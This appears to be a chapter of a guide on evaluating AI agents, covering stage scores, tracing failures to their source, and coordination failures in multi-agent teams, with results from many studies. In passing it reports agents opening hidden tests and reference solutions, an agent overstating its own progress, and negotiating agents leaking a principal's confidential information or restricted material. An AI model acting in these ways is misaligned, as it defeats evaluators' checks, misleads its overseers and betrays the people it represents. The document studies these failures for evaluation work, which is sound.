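If a judge misses a serious planted fault despite having the evidence, an evaluator has good grounds to distrust its score for that kind of failure. Catching the fault is weaker evidence that the score can be trusted, because the natural version may be less obvious. The evaluator can narrow this gap by first reading some of the system's own failed runs and copying their faults into good runs. If the bus agent tends to lose the year when it records a cost, deleting a year is a better test than inventing an absurd price. It also helps to keep some natural failures, label them by hand, and check that the judge catches them about as often as the planted copies.

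## Scoring the stages and tracing a failure to its source

Planted faults test whether a judge can notice a failure. To find where an agent's ordinary runs go wrong, an evaluator has to score the stages of those runs, then work out which low scores come from new mistakes and which come from earlier ones.

### The procedure

1. Divide the run into stages, each ending with something that the next stage uses.
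2. Decide what evidence would show that the agent did each stage well, before looking at any runs.
3. Write a program for every check that has a definite answer, and give the rest to a judge.
4. Show the judge what the stage received as well as what it produced.
5. Report the stage scores beside the total, and mark a stage that the agent never reached as missing, not as zero.

For the bus report, the plan might look like this:

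| Stage | Evidence | Checks by program | Questions for a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | Saved pages | Do the pages cover at least five cities? | Are the sources reliable enough for a budget decision? |
| Extracting facts | Table of costs | Does every row have a year, a currency and a figure that appears on a saved page? | Do the figures include the same kinds of cost in every city? |
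| Writing up | Final report | Does every cost match the table? | Does the conclusion follow from the costs? |

A system can score zero for a stage because it failed earlier. In *ResearchFlow-Eval*, which has seven stages, the system AutoResearchClaw scored zero for analysing results and for writing the paper. Both of its runs had already failed, one because of a missing software import and the other because the system misidentified the dataset, so the zeros aren't evidence that it writes badly.

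The benchmark's total gives 30% of the weight to design and planning, 50% to experiments, and 20% to analysis and writing. Here are two systems with similar totals, with the three parts calculated from their stage scores:

| System | Design and planning | Experiments | Analysis and writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestra | 51.9 | 30.8 | 40.8 | 39.2 |
| DeepScientist | 59.1 | 21.4 | 44.4 | 37.3 |

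DeepScientist planned better than Orchestra but did worse at the experiments, where it got zero for the quality of its results every time.

ResearchFlow-Eval can divide runs into stages because it requires a file at the end of each one. Many agents leave no such files and do things in varying orders. For these agents, *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses milestones, which are events that any acceptable run should include. A model drafts several plans from the task description, and the system keeps a milestone only if it appears in a majority of the valid plans. Each stage ends at a milestone and starts at the last earlier milestone that every route must pass through. A stage therefore includes the retries and detours that led to its milestone.

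DynSTEER starts with program checks that take little compute, such as whether a tool returned an error. If an agent scores badly on a quality, or the judge is uncertain about it, the system grades that quality more closely at the next stage. The paper measures how well the scores separate four models, and on two benchmarks this separation was 85% and 165% higher than with one judgement of the whole run. But the system also gives more weight to qualities on which an agent has scored badly, and this alone can widen the gaps between models' scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro moved from last place to second on one benchmark, and the wider gaps don't show which ranking is right.

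### A stage's own mistakes and inherited ones

A low score for writing may reflect a bad table from an earlier stage rather than bad writing. ResearchFlow-Eval separates these possibilities by running systems in two ways. In an end-to-end run, the agent builds on its own earlier work. In a stagewise run, each stage starts from good versions of all the earlier work, taken from the published paper on which the task is based.

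Three general-purpose systems worked both end to end and from good inputs supplied to them. With the supplied inputs, their scores for experiments rose by 18.9 to 31.4 points, so a large part of their apparent weakness at experiments probably came from earlier stages. The gain may overstate the effect of those stages, because the rubrics follow the same paper that supplied the inputs. An agent with a sound but different plan could lose points in an end-to-end run without having made a mistake. The comparison also covers only one task, decoding movement from brain recordings, which each system ran twice.

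The benchmark also shows that an agent's own progress report is poor evidence that a stage succeeded. In its first run, GPT-6 Astra reported success on eight of the ten claims the task requires an agent to establish, but the judge confirmed only four. The number of confirmed claims also depends on the judge. When judging the first runs of nine systems, Claude Opus 5 accepted 14 of the 90 claims and GPT-6 Astra accepted 5.

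### AgentEval's dependency graph

Stagewise runs require good inputs for every stage, which someone has to prepare. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *AgentEval*, instead use a single trace to estimate which failures an agent's steps inherited. Their method works as follows:

1. A program turns the trace into a graph that links each step to the earlier steps whose output it used. If the agent retried something, the program lays out the attempts in sequence.
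2. The program sorts the steps so that each one comes after the steps it depends on.
3. For each step, a judge sees the outputs of the steps it depends on, but not their scores, and gives a rating from 1 to 5. The rubric varies with the type of step: planning, choosing a tool, setting the tool's parameters, running it or combining results.
4. A step fails if its score is below a threshold, which is 2.5 for setting parameters and 3 for everything else.
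5. If a failed step depends directly on another failed step, the program marks its failure as inherited. If it depends on several, the program picks the one with the lowest score. If it depends on none, the program marks the failure as original.

PaperBench's tree shows which requirements belong together, whereas this graph shows which steps relied on which. Applied to the bus report, the method might give these results:

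| Step | Depends on | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the search | The request | 4.5 | Passes |
| Find sources | Plan | 4.0 | Passes |
| Extract costs | Sources | 1.5 | Original failure |
| Convert currencies | Extracted costs | 2.5 | Inherited from extraction |
| Write the report | Sources, converted costs | 2.0 | Inherited from conversion |

The developer can follow the links back from the report to extraction, and so has one fault to fix instead of three. In Guo and colleagues' 450 test cases, 847 steps failed, but only 312 of these failures were not caused by an earlier step.

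The judge rates most steps by how well they handled the input they received, so a step that copes with bad input, for example by retrying, can pass. But the rule in the last part of the method can hide a second mistake. If the agent also invents a saving while writing the report, the program will still mark that failure as inherited. The result also depends on the threshold. If extraction had scored 3.1, it would have passed, and the program would have traced the failure to currency conversion.

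To test the method, experts rated 987 steps from 150 runs of customer-service, data-analysis and document-processing agents, and 195 of the steps failed. The researchers then compared three ways of using the same judge, GPT-4o:

| What the judge scores | Share of failing steps found | Original failure correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 0.41 | Not applicable |
| Each step separately | 0.67 | 38% |
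| Each step with its dependencies | 0.89 | 72% |

The first figure, 0.41, is low because that method inspects only the last step and can detect an earlier failure only if it visibly damages the final output. The figure measures how many failing steps the method can't detect, not how badly the judge assesses the step it inspects. It also counts steps, but someone using an overall score may only want to know whether the run failed.

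The comparison between the other two rows is fairer, since both methods score every step with the same rubrics. The rise from 0.67 to 0.89 can't come from the rule about inherited failures, because the program applies that rule only after a step has failed. It more likely comes from letting the judge see what each step had received. An evaluator could get much of that benefit by showing the judge each step's input, without building a full graph. The graph is more important for identifying the original failure, where accuracy nearly doubled, to 72%. That is close to human performance, since pairs of human experts agreed on the original failure 81% of the time.

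When the method blamed the wrong step, that step was usually next to the right one. The most common cause of these errors was that separate failures had converged on a single step. In 30 failed runs, Guo and colleagues replaced the blamed step's output with a correct one and had the judge rescore what followed. Those scores improved in 26 of the runs, though they acknowledge that this partly reflects how the judge reacts to better context.

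The agents' runs averaged only about four to six steps. On traces from two outside benchmarks, one for customer service and one for coding, the method still found 78% to 83% of failing steps, compared with 35% to 38% when checking the final output alone. It correctly identified the original failure in only 52% to 61% of cases. It also works less well when an agent loops for a long time or the trace doesn't record what depended on what.

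Setting up the method for a new kind of task took 20 to 30 hours of work. In a four-month trial, the method traced 23% of the customer-service agent's failures to one bug, which cut off company policies as the agent retrieved them. Fixing the bug lowered the agent's failure rate by 8 percentage points.

### Loose and strict totals

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SkillForgeBench*, combine individual checks into totals in two ways. Their 842 tasks come from written procedures for professional work, such as verifying citations. Completion criteria cover the files that the agent produces. Process criteria cover the trace, including whether the agent followed the required steps and made the required checks, so they can catch some runs that end well after a poor process, like the lucky passes in software. The two totals for a task are

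loose score = criteria met ÷ all criteria

strict score = 1 if the run meets every criterion, and 0 otherwise

Suppose two agents each write ten bus reports, and each report has ten criteria to meet. Agent A meets nine criteria in every report. Agent B meets all ten in eight reports but only five in the other two.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 90 of 100 | 80 + 10 = 90 of 100 |
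| Loose score | 90% | 90% |
| Reports that meet every criterion | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Strict score | 0% | 80% |

If the transport office has to correct a report whenever anything is missing, B is much more useful. A might be easier to improve, because the same criterion could be failing every time.

The benchmark's results show similar gaps. These are four of the eight models, all of which could read the written procedure:

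| Model | Completion, loose | Completion, strict | Process, loose | Process, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.7% | 40.9% | 87.9% | 27.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 84.1% | 36.8% | 86.7% | 28.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 28.5% | 76.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 12.6% | 63.1% | 2.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that loose scores hide serious unreliability. Sonnet 4.6's results support this conclusion. The model scored only about 4 points below Opus 4.8 on loose completion, but its strict process score was little more than a third as high. However, much of the gap between loose and strict scores arises because strict scoring requires a model to meet every criterion. In the sample that experts reviewed, tasks averaged about eight completion criteria. If Opus 4.8 had an independent 85.7% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all eight about 30% of the time. It met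 every criterion in 40.9% of tasks, presumably because its failures clustered in the harder tasks.

Strict scores are also sensitive to the length of the rubric and to errors by the judge. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that a run has met, a perfect run will get a strict score of zero about 22% of the time with eight criteria and about 70% of the time with 40. An evaluator can reduce the problem by applying the strict rule only to essential requirements and having a person review runs that fail just one of them.

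A strict total is even less informative about stages than a loose one, because a report with a missing year and a report with invented sources both get zero. Calculating the strict and loose scores separately for each stage avoids this.

### Checking evidence without a judge

Programs can check some parts of an agent's process that seem to need judgement. In *GroundEval*, Flynt (2026) asked an agent 96 questions about a simulated company with records in nine systems, including email, Slack and Jira. Some were about whether an event had failed to happen, what a given employee could have known on a certain date, or whether one event had led to another.

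The program compares the agent's searches and the documents it opened with what Flynt calls a contract. The contract lists the places the agent must check, who may read which records, and which dates count. The method drafts the contract by observing a run of the agent, and a person then corrects it. That review is essential, because a draft based on one run will omit any check that the agent never thought to make. The score combines the answer with the path the agent took to reach it:

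score = (answer weight × answer score + path weight × path score) × (1 − v)²

Here v is the share of tool calls that broke a rule about access or dates. If half of the calls broke a rule, the agent would keep a quarter of its score. For questions about events that didn't happen, the path has a weight of 0.7 and the answer 0.3.

In one case, the agent had to say whether someone had created a certain page in the company's records. The page existed, but the agent said no without opening it. Two language models that read only the question and the reply scored the reply 0.90 and 0.85. GroundEval gave the answer 0 and the path 0.273, for a combined score of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191. The paper's abstract contrasts the two models' scores with a GroundEval score of 0.000, which is the answer score alone.

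The case doesn't show that programs judge traces better than models do, because the models never saw the trace. The agent's answer was also wrong, so an answer check would have caught the failure. The same is true of the paper's other two detailed examples. None of the three shows an agent reaching a correct answer through improper evidence, which is the failure that most requires a check on the path.

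The method still suits claims that something doesn't exist. If the bus report says that none of eight cities had higher maintenance costs after switching, a program can check whether the agent opened the accounts of all eight, though not whether it understood them. The program will give the same result every time it grades the same trace, which is useful for comparing versions of an agent.

### From related steps to causes

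Finding a step that is related to an error is much easier than finding the step that caused it. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) collected 1,600 web-search runs from 16 models. A judge first checked each part of the final answers against the pages the agent had cited. Two other judges then read the traces round by round and marked rounds with content related to the parts that were wrong. When they disagreed, a third call to a model decided.

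When people reviewed 317 of the resulting links, 311 connected a round to a wrong answer through a shared detail, such as a name or a price. But a separate audit looked for rounds in which the agent had committed to a mistake and found none, although the automatic method had raised 349 flags. Liu and colleagues therefore don't present the links as causes. If the bus report gives the wrong cost for Oslo, this kind of method might point to the step where the agent opened Oslo's accounts. That step could have been correct, and the agent could have made the mistake later, when it copied the figure.

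The links can save a reviewer time by showing which parts of a long trace to read. In 46.5% of the runs with at least one link, the earliest link was in the first five rounds, but the links can't show how early an agent goes wrong, because the earliest one may only mark when the agent first came across the subject.

### Naming the decisive step

Failure attribution means identifying what caused a failure. Most later work defines the task as the 2025 benchmark Who&When did. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs by groups of agents, and experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. A model has to name both from the log. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' accuracy at naming the step was close to random.

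In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) reran the original method and compared it with their own, AgentLocate. In AgentLocate, a judge first proposes an agent and a step as the source of the failure. Three more calls, with differently worded prompts, then review the trace and give their own answers, each with a confidence from 0 to 1. The answer with the highest total confidence wins. If one reviewer picks step 6 with a confidence of 0.9 and the others pick step 4 with 0.6 and 0.5, step 4 wins by 1.1 to 0.9. The researchers then fine-tune the judge on these reviews and use it on new runs.

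In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called TraceElephant from 220 failures in three agent systems. Its traces include the inputs to each step as well as the outputs. In their main method, an agent searches the trace for the cause. In a second version, it also reruns the system from a suspected step to test its guess.

Some of these tests gave the model the correct answer to the original task, which helps it see where the run went off course:

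| Method and benchmark | Correct answer given? | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method with GPT-4o, Who&When | No | 52.4% | 11.9% |
| AgentLocate with Qwen-7B, Who&When | No | 69.0% | 38.1% |
| Search of the trace, TraceElephant | No | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Search of the trace, TraceElephant | Yes | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Search and reruns, TraceElephant | No | 60.6% | 27.6% |
| Search and reruns, TraceElephant | Yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |

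The two benchmarks contain different runs, so their rows aren't directly comparable. The 38.1% is AgentLocate's best result across four models and two ways of reading the log. The published percentages imply only 42 test runs, so the 38.1% has a margin of error of about ±15 points. With another model, Llama-8B, AgentLocate and the original method tied at 23.8%. Newer models may do better than those in either study.

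Even when given the correct answer, the methods tested on TraceElephant named the right step in only about a third of cases. Open-ended work such as the bus report has no single correct answer, so the results without one are a better guide. The evidence in the trace made more difference than the answer. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy at naming the step fell from 30% to 17%. They also estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from the log, because it contains only the agents' outputs.

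### When several steps share the blame

Accuracy may be low partly because a failure doesn't always have one decisive step. Suppose one agent invents a cost for Oslo, and a second agent, whose job is to check every cost, misses the error. Xia and colleagues look for the earliest step where a single correction would have turned failure into success, so they would choose the first agent's invention. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. They would choose the checker's miss, because the run could still have succeeded until then. A developer could reasonably fix either agent, but a benchmark that accepts only one answer will count the other as wrong.

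A case from Who&When is similarly ambiguous. A user asked for an estimate of earnings from collecting bottles, using prices from Wikipedia. One agent repeatedly failed to find a price, and another then assumed one. Xia and colleagues treat the assumption as the decisive failure, though the failed searches made it more likely. They also found that attribution methods often wrongly traced failures to agents in late checking or retrieval roles, where earlier mistakes first become visible, though these agents did cause many of the real failures.

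Expert labels reflect this uncertainty. In TraceElephant, the first round of labels had a Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that allows for chance, of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. To study such disagreement, In and colleagues had three experts independently mark every step they thought contributed to each of 289 failures. The experts differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. For instance, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

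The researchers kept all the labels and the experts' reasons, and ranked steps by how many experts had marked them. They report that models asked several times find many of the same steps as the experts. On this view, earlier benchmarks underestimated models by accepting only one answer. But accepting several answers also makes it easier to match one by luck, so evaluators should compare the results with random guesses.

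Ranking the steps is often more useful to a developer than naming a single one. A step that all three experts marked is a good place to start, while a mark from only one expert may reflect that expert's preference about how to do the task.

### When simple guesses do as well

High accuracy can be misleading too, as the wording that gave away planted errors in Who&When Pro showed. In their October 2026 audit, Xu and Gao found related problems in other data:

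- In runs by agents that watch videos, always naming the last step was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1.
- On AFTraj, a word classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3% when planted and natural failures were counted together.
- On Aegis, which asks for all the faulty agents, blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%.

A judge can be doing more than guessing even when its score only equals a baseline's. On AFTraj, GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 failures that the classifier missed. On Aegis, it named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming everyone, a large difference that the choice of measure had hidden.

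The mix of failures in a test can also decide which method ranks first. On AFTraj, a classifier trained on a model's internal activity beat DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only because planted errors made up 66.3% of the test. DeepSeek would have been ahead if their share had been below 63.0%.

Xu and Gao didn't audit the original Who&When or TraceElephant, so their findings don't show that those benchmarks have the same flaws. An evaluator can run similar checks on any labelled set of failures by trying a few crude rules, such as always blaming the last step or the busiest agent. The most informative figure is the judge's accuracy on the cases that a crude rule gets wrong.

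Evaluators can test a diagnosis of a failure in their own system by correcting the suspected step's output and rerunning everything after it, preferably several times. If the bus report comes out right with a corrected cost table, fixing extraction is worthwhile, even if a better checker would also have caught the mistake.

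## Detecting coordination failures between agents

When several agents share a task, each can do its own part well and the team can still fail. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) gave teams of coding agents an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and of four, with several consecutive steps per agent, passed the tests in nine of ten runs. With eight agents and one step each, all ten runs failed at the same handover. The agents computing the tax and formatting the invoices never settled whether to round at each step or once at the end, although their instructions were compatible and the teams discussed rounding in every run. Every agent used the same model, so the smaller teams' results suggest that it could do each step.

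The tests caught this failure, but a failed test doesn't show that poor coordination between agents caused it. An overall score can also hide a weak agent if its partner is strong. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models solve puzzles scored from 0 to 1. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.932 and two copies of GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.352. Mixed pairs averaged 0.706 or 0.756, depending on which model spoke first, both above the 0.642 midpoint between the same-model averages. An evaluator who saw only the mixed score might conclude that both agents were fairly good.

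### The MAST taxonomy

Many researchers start from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Cemri's team read 150 traces without a fixed list of categories, grouped the problems they found, and refined the definitions until annotators agreed closely (Cohen's kappa 0.88). The resulting 14 failure modes include withholding information that another agent needs, ignoring another agent's input and stopping too early. The annotators had helped refine the definitions, so people who apply them to new traces may agree less.

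The failure modes fall into three categories, which *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) calls specification issues, inter-agent misalignment and verification failures. Only the second name refers to coordination, but a vague division of roles or a missing check can also cause a bad handover. An evaluator who counts only misalignment will therefore probably underestimate coordination failures.

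*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding risks in how company agents interact, used a model to audit 100 of the traces collected for MAST, and the model reported 29 problems. In a recurring pattern, one agent made an error or expressed uncertainty, and a later agent treated the statement as fact. In the bus example, a researcher agent might note that a cost is "probably from 2019", and the writer might present it as the 2019 cost. The report would read well, and only the messages between the agents would show where the doubt was dropped.

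### Comparing a team with one agent

A plain success rate can reveal the cost of coordination if the evaluator also gives the whole task to a single agent. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, did this with 30 computing tasks, such as finding the largest number in a dataset or sorting it. They divided the data equally among 2 to 100 agents, which had to communicate to find the answer. The relative coordination cost is

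cost = 1 − (team's success rate ÷ single agent's success rate)

On the simplest tasks, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent with all the data succeeded 96.7% of the time and a team of two succeeded 82.0% of the time. The cost is 1 − 82.0 ÷ 96.7, or 15.2%. These are some of the results for the simplest tasks, where one agent can collect everyone's partial results, and for the hardest, where any agent may need data from any other:

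| Agents | Simplest: single | Simplest: team | Cost | Hardest: single | Hardest: team | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15.2% | 80.0% | 41.0% | 48.8% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 9.0% | 85.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 45.9% | 26.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The amount of data grew with team size, so the single-agent columns are needed to separate the effect of larger inputs from that of coordination. On the simplest tasks, team success fell from 82% to 10%, while the success of a single agent with the same data fell from 96.7% to 20%, so much of the decline came from larger inputs. Comparing the team with a single agent also becomes unreliable when the single agent rarely succeeds. The published percentages are consistent with 30 single-agent runs per entry and, if so, the last entry of 10.0% represents three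 successes.

The formula measures everything that goes wrong when a team replaces one agent, including an agent's own mistakes. Liu and colleagues used the logs to classify about 300 runs, about half of which had failed. In 112 runs, an agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough of the others. In one case it had contacted only 28 of the 100 agents. In 90 runs the agents gave different answers, and in 86 an agent received all the data but miscalculated, for example answering 619 instead of 620. Some runs had more than one of these problems. The wrong sum is arguably an ordinary arithmetic error, though the formula counts it as a coordination failure. The benchmark is also strict, because every agent has to submit the correct answer, whereas a real team might need only one final report.

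Sun and colleagues separated some of these causes with an extra control. They split each of 32 kinds of puzzle into two partial views, neither of which was enough to solve it, and tested 11 models in three setups: one agent with the full puzzle, two copies of the same model with one view each, and, as the extra control, one agent that received both partial views and had to merge them itself. The collaboration tax is the score in the first setup minus the score in the second.

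| Kind of puzzle | One agent, full puzzle | One agent, both views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as timetables | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

For spatial puzzles, the tax is 0.748 − 0.426 = 0.322. Merging the views accounts for 0.049 of this, and the remaining 0.273, or 85%, appears when two agents divide the work. The single agent also got one chance to review its answer. Partners in a pair can reconsider each time they exchange messages, so without this review the comparison could have favoured the pair.

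The tax can be negative. With both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two copies did better on the constraint puzzles than one working alone, perhaps because a partner sometimes prompts a useful second look. A tax near zero doesn't prove that the agents coordinated perfectly, because the benefit of a second look may have offset the harm from a bad handover.

To find out what went wrong in the conversations, Sun and colleagues had a judge check whether every claim had a source, whether an agent asked its partner for a specific fact, whether the pair combined their information before deciding, and whether the partner recalculated the answer. In one maze, an agent drew a combined map with a wall on one square, then proposed a route through that square and ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner could not object. In 67% of failed runs, at least two of the four behaviours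 were missing. The judge agreed moderately to substantially with a majority of four experts (kappa 0.51 to 0.73).

Telling the agents to do all four things recovered about 38% of the tax, give or take about 14 points. This is better evidence than the judge's labels alone that the conversations caused some of the failures. However, the tasks were artificial puzzles and most of the models are now old, so the tax may be a different size for current agents writing reports.

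An evaluator can also award separate points for work that requires cooperation. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) does this in a survival game where some resources and enemies require several agents. On the hardest setting, teams of GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the points for ordinary tasks but only 4.2% of the coordination points. Teams of Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% and 17.5% respectively. GPT-5.4's agents also traded resources more than any other model's, so frequent cooperative actions don't guarantee success on tasks that need close coordination.

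### Agents that work for different people

A single-agent control is harder to arrange when the agents represent parties who wouldn't share all their information. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues studied agents with separate principals (the people or organisations they act for) in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026). Their study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, from legal work to price negotiations, with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent had its own private files and tools and could reach the others only by message.

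The researchers derived 20 failure modes from the traces, in four groups: finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, checking claims, and serving the agent's own principal within the rules. They also gave separate grades for what the environment recorded, whether the final product was correct, and how each agent behaved in its messages.

A good score for the final product often hid poor coordination. In one run, a lead agent wrote a zoning report and said that nobody had supplied the relevant excerpts from the local ordinance. The only other agent had them, but the lead had never contacted it. The report still scored 0.91. In another run, a lead filed a legal memo before receiving an assessment from the agent that held the expert report, and the memo scored 0.95.

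Changing the lead agent changed rubric scores considerably, but changing only the specialists produced roughly equal numbers of wins and losses. The scores were based on the final document, which the lead wrote, and longer documents tended to score higher. The lead could also meet many criteria using its own files. The result is therefore better evidence about the rubrics than about the value of specialists. To test coordination on the bus report, an evaluator could give Oslo's accounts to only one agent and include a criterion that requires a figure found only in those accounts.

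The clearest case is a settlement over a service outage. The agents for the vendor and the client both filed an agreed credit of $24,000, and the run passed all ten outcome checks, five for each side. The checks covered, for example, whether the amounts matched and whether the vendor's agent had authority to offer that much. But while contesting the credit, the vendor's agent had revealed the cause of the outage, which its principal had told it to keep confidential. A judge that read the messages gave the vendor's agent 4 out of 10 for conduct. A confidentiality check could have caught the disclosure, but only by examining the conversation, because nothing was wrong with the filed agreement.

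To score conduct, a judge also needs to see each agent's instructions. A negotiator that withholds its lowest acceptable price is serving its principal, but a compliance agent that withholds evidence of a breach may be failing its principal. A judge that penalised all secrecy would wrongly penalise the negotiator.

Shekkizhar and colleagues studied many runs and found none in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. However, models did much of the tagging, and people checked only part of it. Each model also ran in the agent software that suited it, so the study can't separate the effects of the model from those of the software. The researchers make claims about which failures occur, but not about how common each one is.

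### Measuring messages and shared files

Destefanis and Aste measured coordination directly in 1,902 runs of coding teams. They turned each run's log into a network of agents and files. A message links two agents, and an agent is linked to any file it reads or writes. Every link has a time and an estimated cost. Including files matters because agents often coordinate through them without sending messages, so counting only messages would make such a team look inactive.

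The agents' communication networks differed by task. In teams of eight, when several agents each held part of one specification, an agent exchanged repeated messages with an average of 5.5 of its 7 colleagues. When the work was a chain of steps, the average was 3.0. An evaluator should therefore compare a network with what the task requires, because a sparse network is not in itself a sign of coordination failure.

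More messages don't mean better coordination either. In the eight-agent teams on the shared specification, four agents had no part of it to share, yet they sent 62% of the messages, largely because they had to ask the others for everything. The network also leaves out the messages' content. It can show that the two agents in the invoice task were responsible for adjoining steps, but someone has to read the messages and code to learn that they disagreed about rounding.

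The researchers also planted a disagreement by giving two agents different rules about whether an order with a quantity of zero was valid. Two-agent teams failed 37% of these runs. The hidden tests accepted only one of the rules, so a team that noticed the conflict, discussed it sensibly and chose the other rule still failed. An evaluator who plants this kind of conflict should give separate scores for noticing it and for choosing the expected rule.

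Agents had also been opening the hidden tests and the reference solution, which the researchers had left within reach. This was visible in the logs but not in the test results. The researchers then replaced the hidden material with decoys in 244 further runs. Agents looked for it in about four fifths of those runs, though no prompt had told them to. A passing result in the original runs is therefore weaker evidence of good teamwork than it appears.

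### Failures caught before the end

A mistake at a handover may do no harm if a later agent corrects it. For each run, Ma and colleagues therefore record six things:

- whether the workflow contains an interaction where the failure could occur
- whether anything went wrong along the way, such as a skipped check
- whether the coordination failure itself occurred
- whether it reached the final decision or someone outside the workflow
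- whether a later step stopped it
- whether the workflow still completed its task

One study tested ten models in each of five simulated company workflows, for a total of 1,158 runs. In one workflow, several service agents could each approve small payments to the same customer, and the combined total exceeded the company's limit in 47 of 60 runs. A grader who looks at a single payment could miss this problem, but a program that adds up the payments would catch it.

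Another workflow passed information about a discount from a meeting to a summary, then a customer database, then an email. In one run, a finance manager said they were personally inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee had not approved it. The summary left out that limitation, the database recorded the request as reviewed, and the email told the customer that the discount was approved. In total, 96 runs of this workflow contained a similar handover error, and later steps caught 60 of these errors before they reached the customer.

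Later steps were much less effective at stopping leaks. When one agent asked a specialist for information on someone else's behalf, the specialist disclosed restricted material 73 times, and the first agent passed it on 70 times. The specialist could have asked what the person was allowed to see, but it did not do so in any of the 90 runs.

An overall score for the final email would count the 60 corrected errors as successes. That is reasonable if the company only wants to know what customers received. A developer also needs to know how often the team relies on the last check, because removing it to save time could let many more errors reach customers. Reporting both the number of errors made and the number caught would give the company and the developer what they need.

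Ma and colleagues also tested repairs. When the software passed on the original requester's permissions with each request, there were no leaks in 20 new runs, and the agents still responded to the task every time. This is good evidence about the cause, as is rerunning an agent after correcting a suspected step. But the retest used only one model set-up, and with 20 runs the true leak rate could still be as high as about 14%.

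### How much of a gain is noise

Developers often add shared memory or a new way of passing messages, then report that the team's score rose by a few points. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) asked how much scores differ when the added mechanism can't do anything. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 retail tasks from tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark in Im's study. One version of the agent had no coordination mechanism. In another, when the agent repeated an action from an earlier failed attempt, the software added a warning to the action's result. On the first attempt there were no earlier failures to warn about, so the two versions were set up to behave identically.

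Even so, the version without warnings succeeded on 21 tasks where the other failed, and the reverse happened on 11, a gap of 10 points. When the researchers repeated the experiment, each version won 13 tasks. Pooling both rounds gives

gap = (34 − 24) ÷ 200 = 5 points

with a 95% interval from −2 to 12. A comparison with a third version, which would have read a summary of earlier failures, was more misleading. That version led the one with warnings by 18 points in the first round, a statistically significant result, although there were still no failures to summarise. In the second round it was 3 points behind.

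Seven of the ten published coordination gains that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy collected are smaller than 12 points. One of these, from Silo-Bench, is a difference of about 6 points between sending messages to individual agents and broadcasting them to everyone. The gains may still be real, because the original studies used other models, tasks and measures. The noise also varies between tests, and in a smaller test on airline tasks, versions that should have been identical scored almost the same. Each study therefore needs to measure its own noise by running the same comparison with the mechanism inactive.

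The researchers also recommend reporting results for the attempts in which the mechanism could have acted. In their study, these were second attempts at tasks that both versions had failed the first time. They found no detectable benefit from either mechanism, but the two versions had different outcomes on only 8 to 17 tasks in each comparison, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Detecting a 10-point improvement reliably would take about 388 tasks per version, or 249 if both versions attempt the same tasks. Detecting a 5-point improvement would take 1,565 or 1,003, respectively.

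Small samples can mislead in the same way when an evaluator changes how a team is organised. In one of Destefanis and Aste's comparisons on the conflicting rules, four-agent teams with a named coordinator succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, and teams without one succeeded in 5 of 10. Ten more runs without a coordinator brought that group's total to 12 of 20, and the difference was no longer convincing. The networks also showed no sign that the other agents had organised themselves around the coordinator.

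The larger gaps between teams and single agents are less likely to be noise. In Silo-Bench, two agents scored 39 points below one agent on the hardest tasks. On the simplest tasks the gap was about 15 points, which is also about the margin of error with roughly 30 runs for each. An evaluator who finds a gap this close to the margin of error should repeat the runs before redesigning the team.

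## Deciding whether stage scores are worth having

Before collecting any stage scores, an evaluator can tell with almost no extra work whether each run's output passed its visible check and how much time and computing the run used. A sceptic can argue that this information is enough, because a bad process often ends in a failed check or an unusually long run, so a stage score may mostly repeat it.

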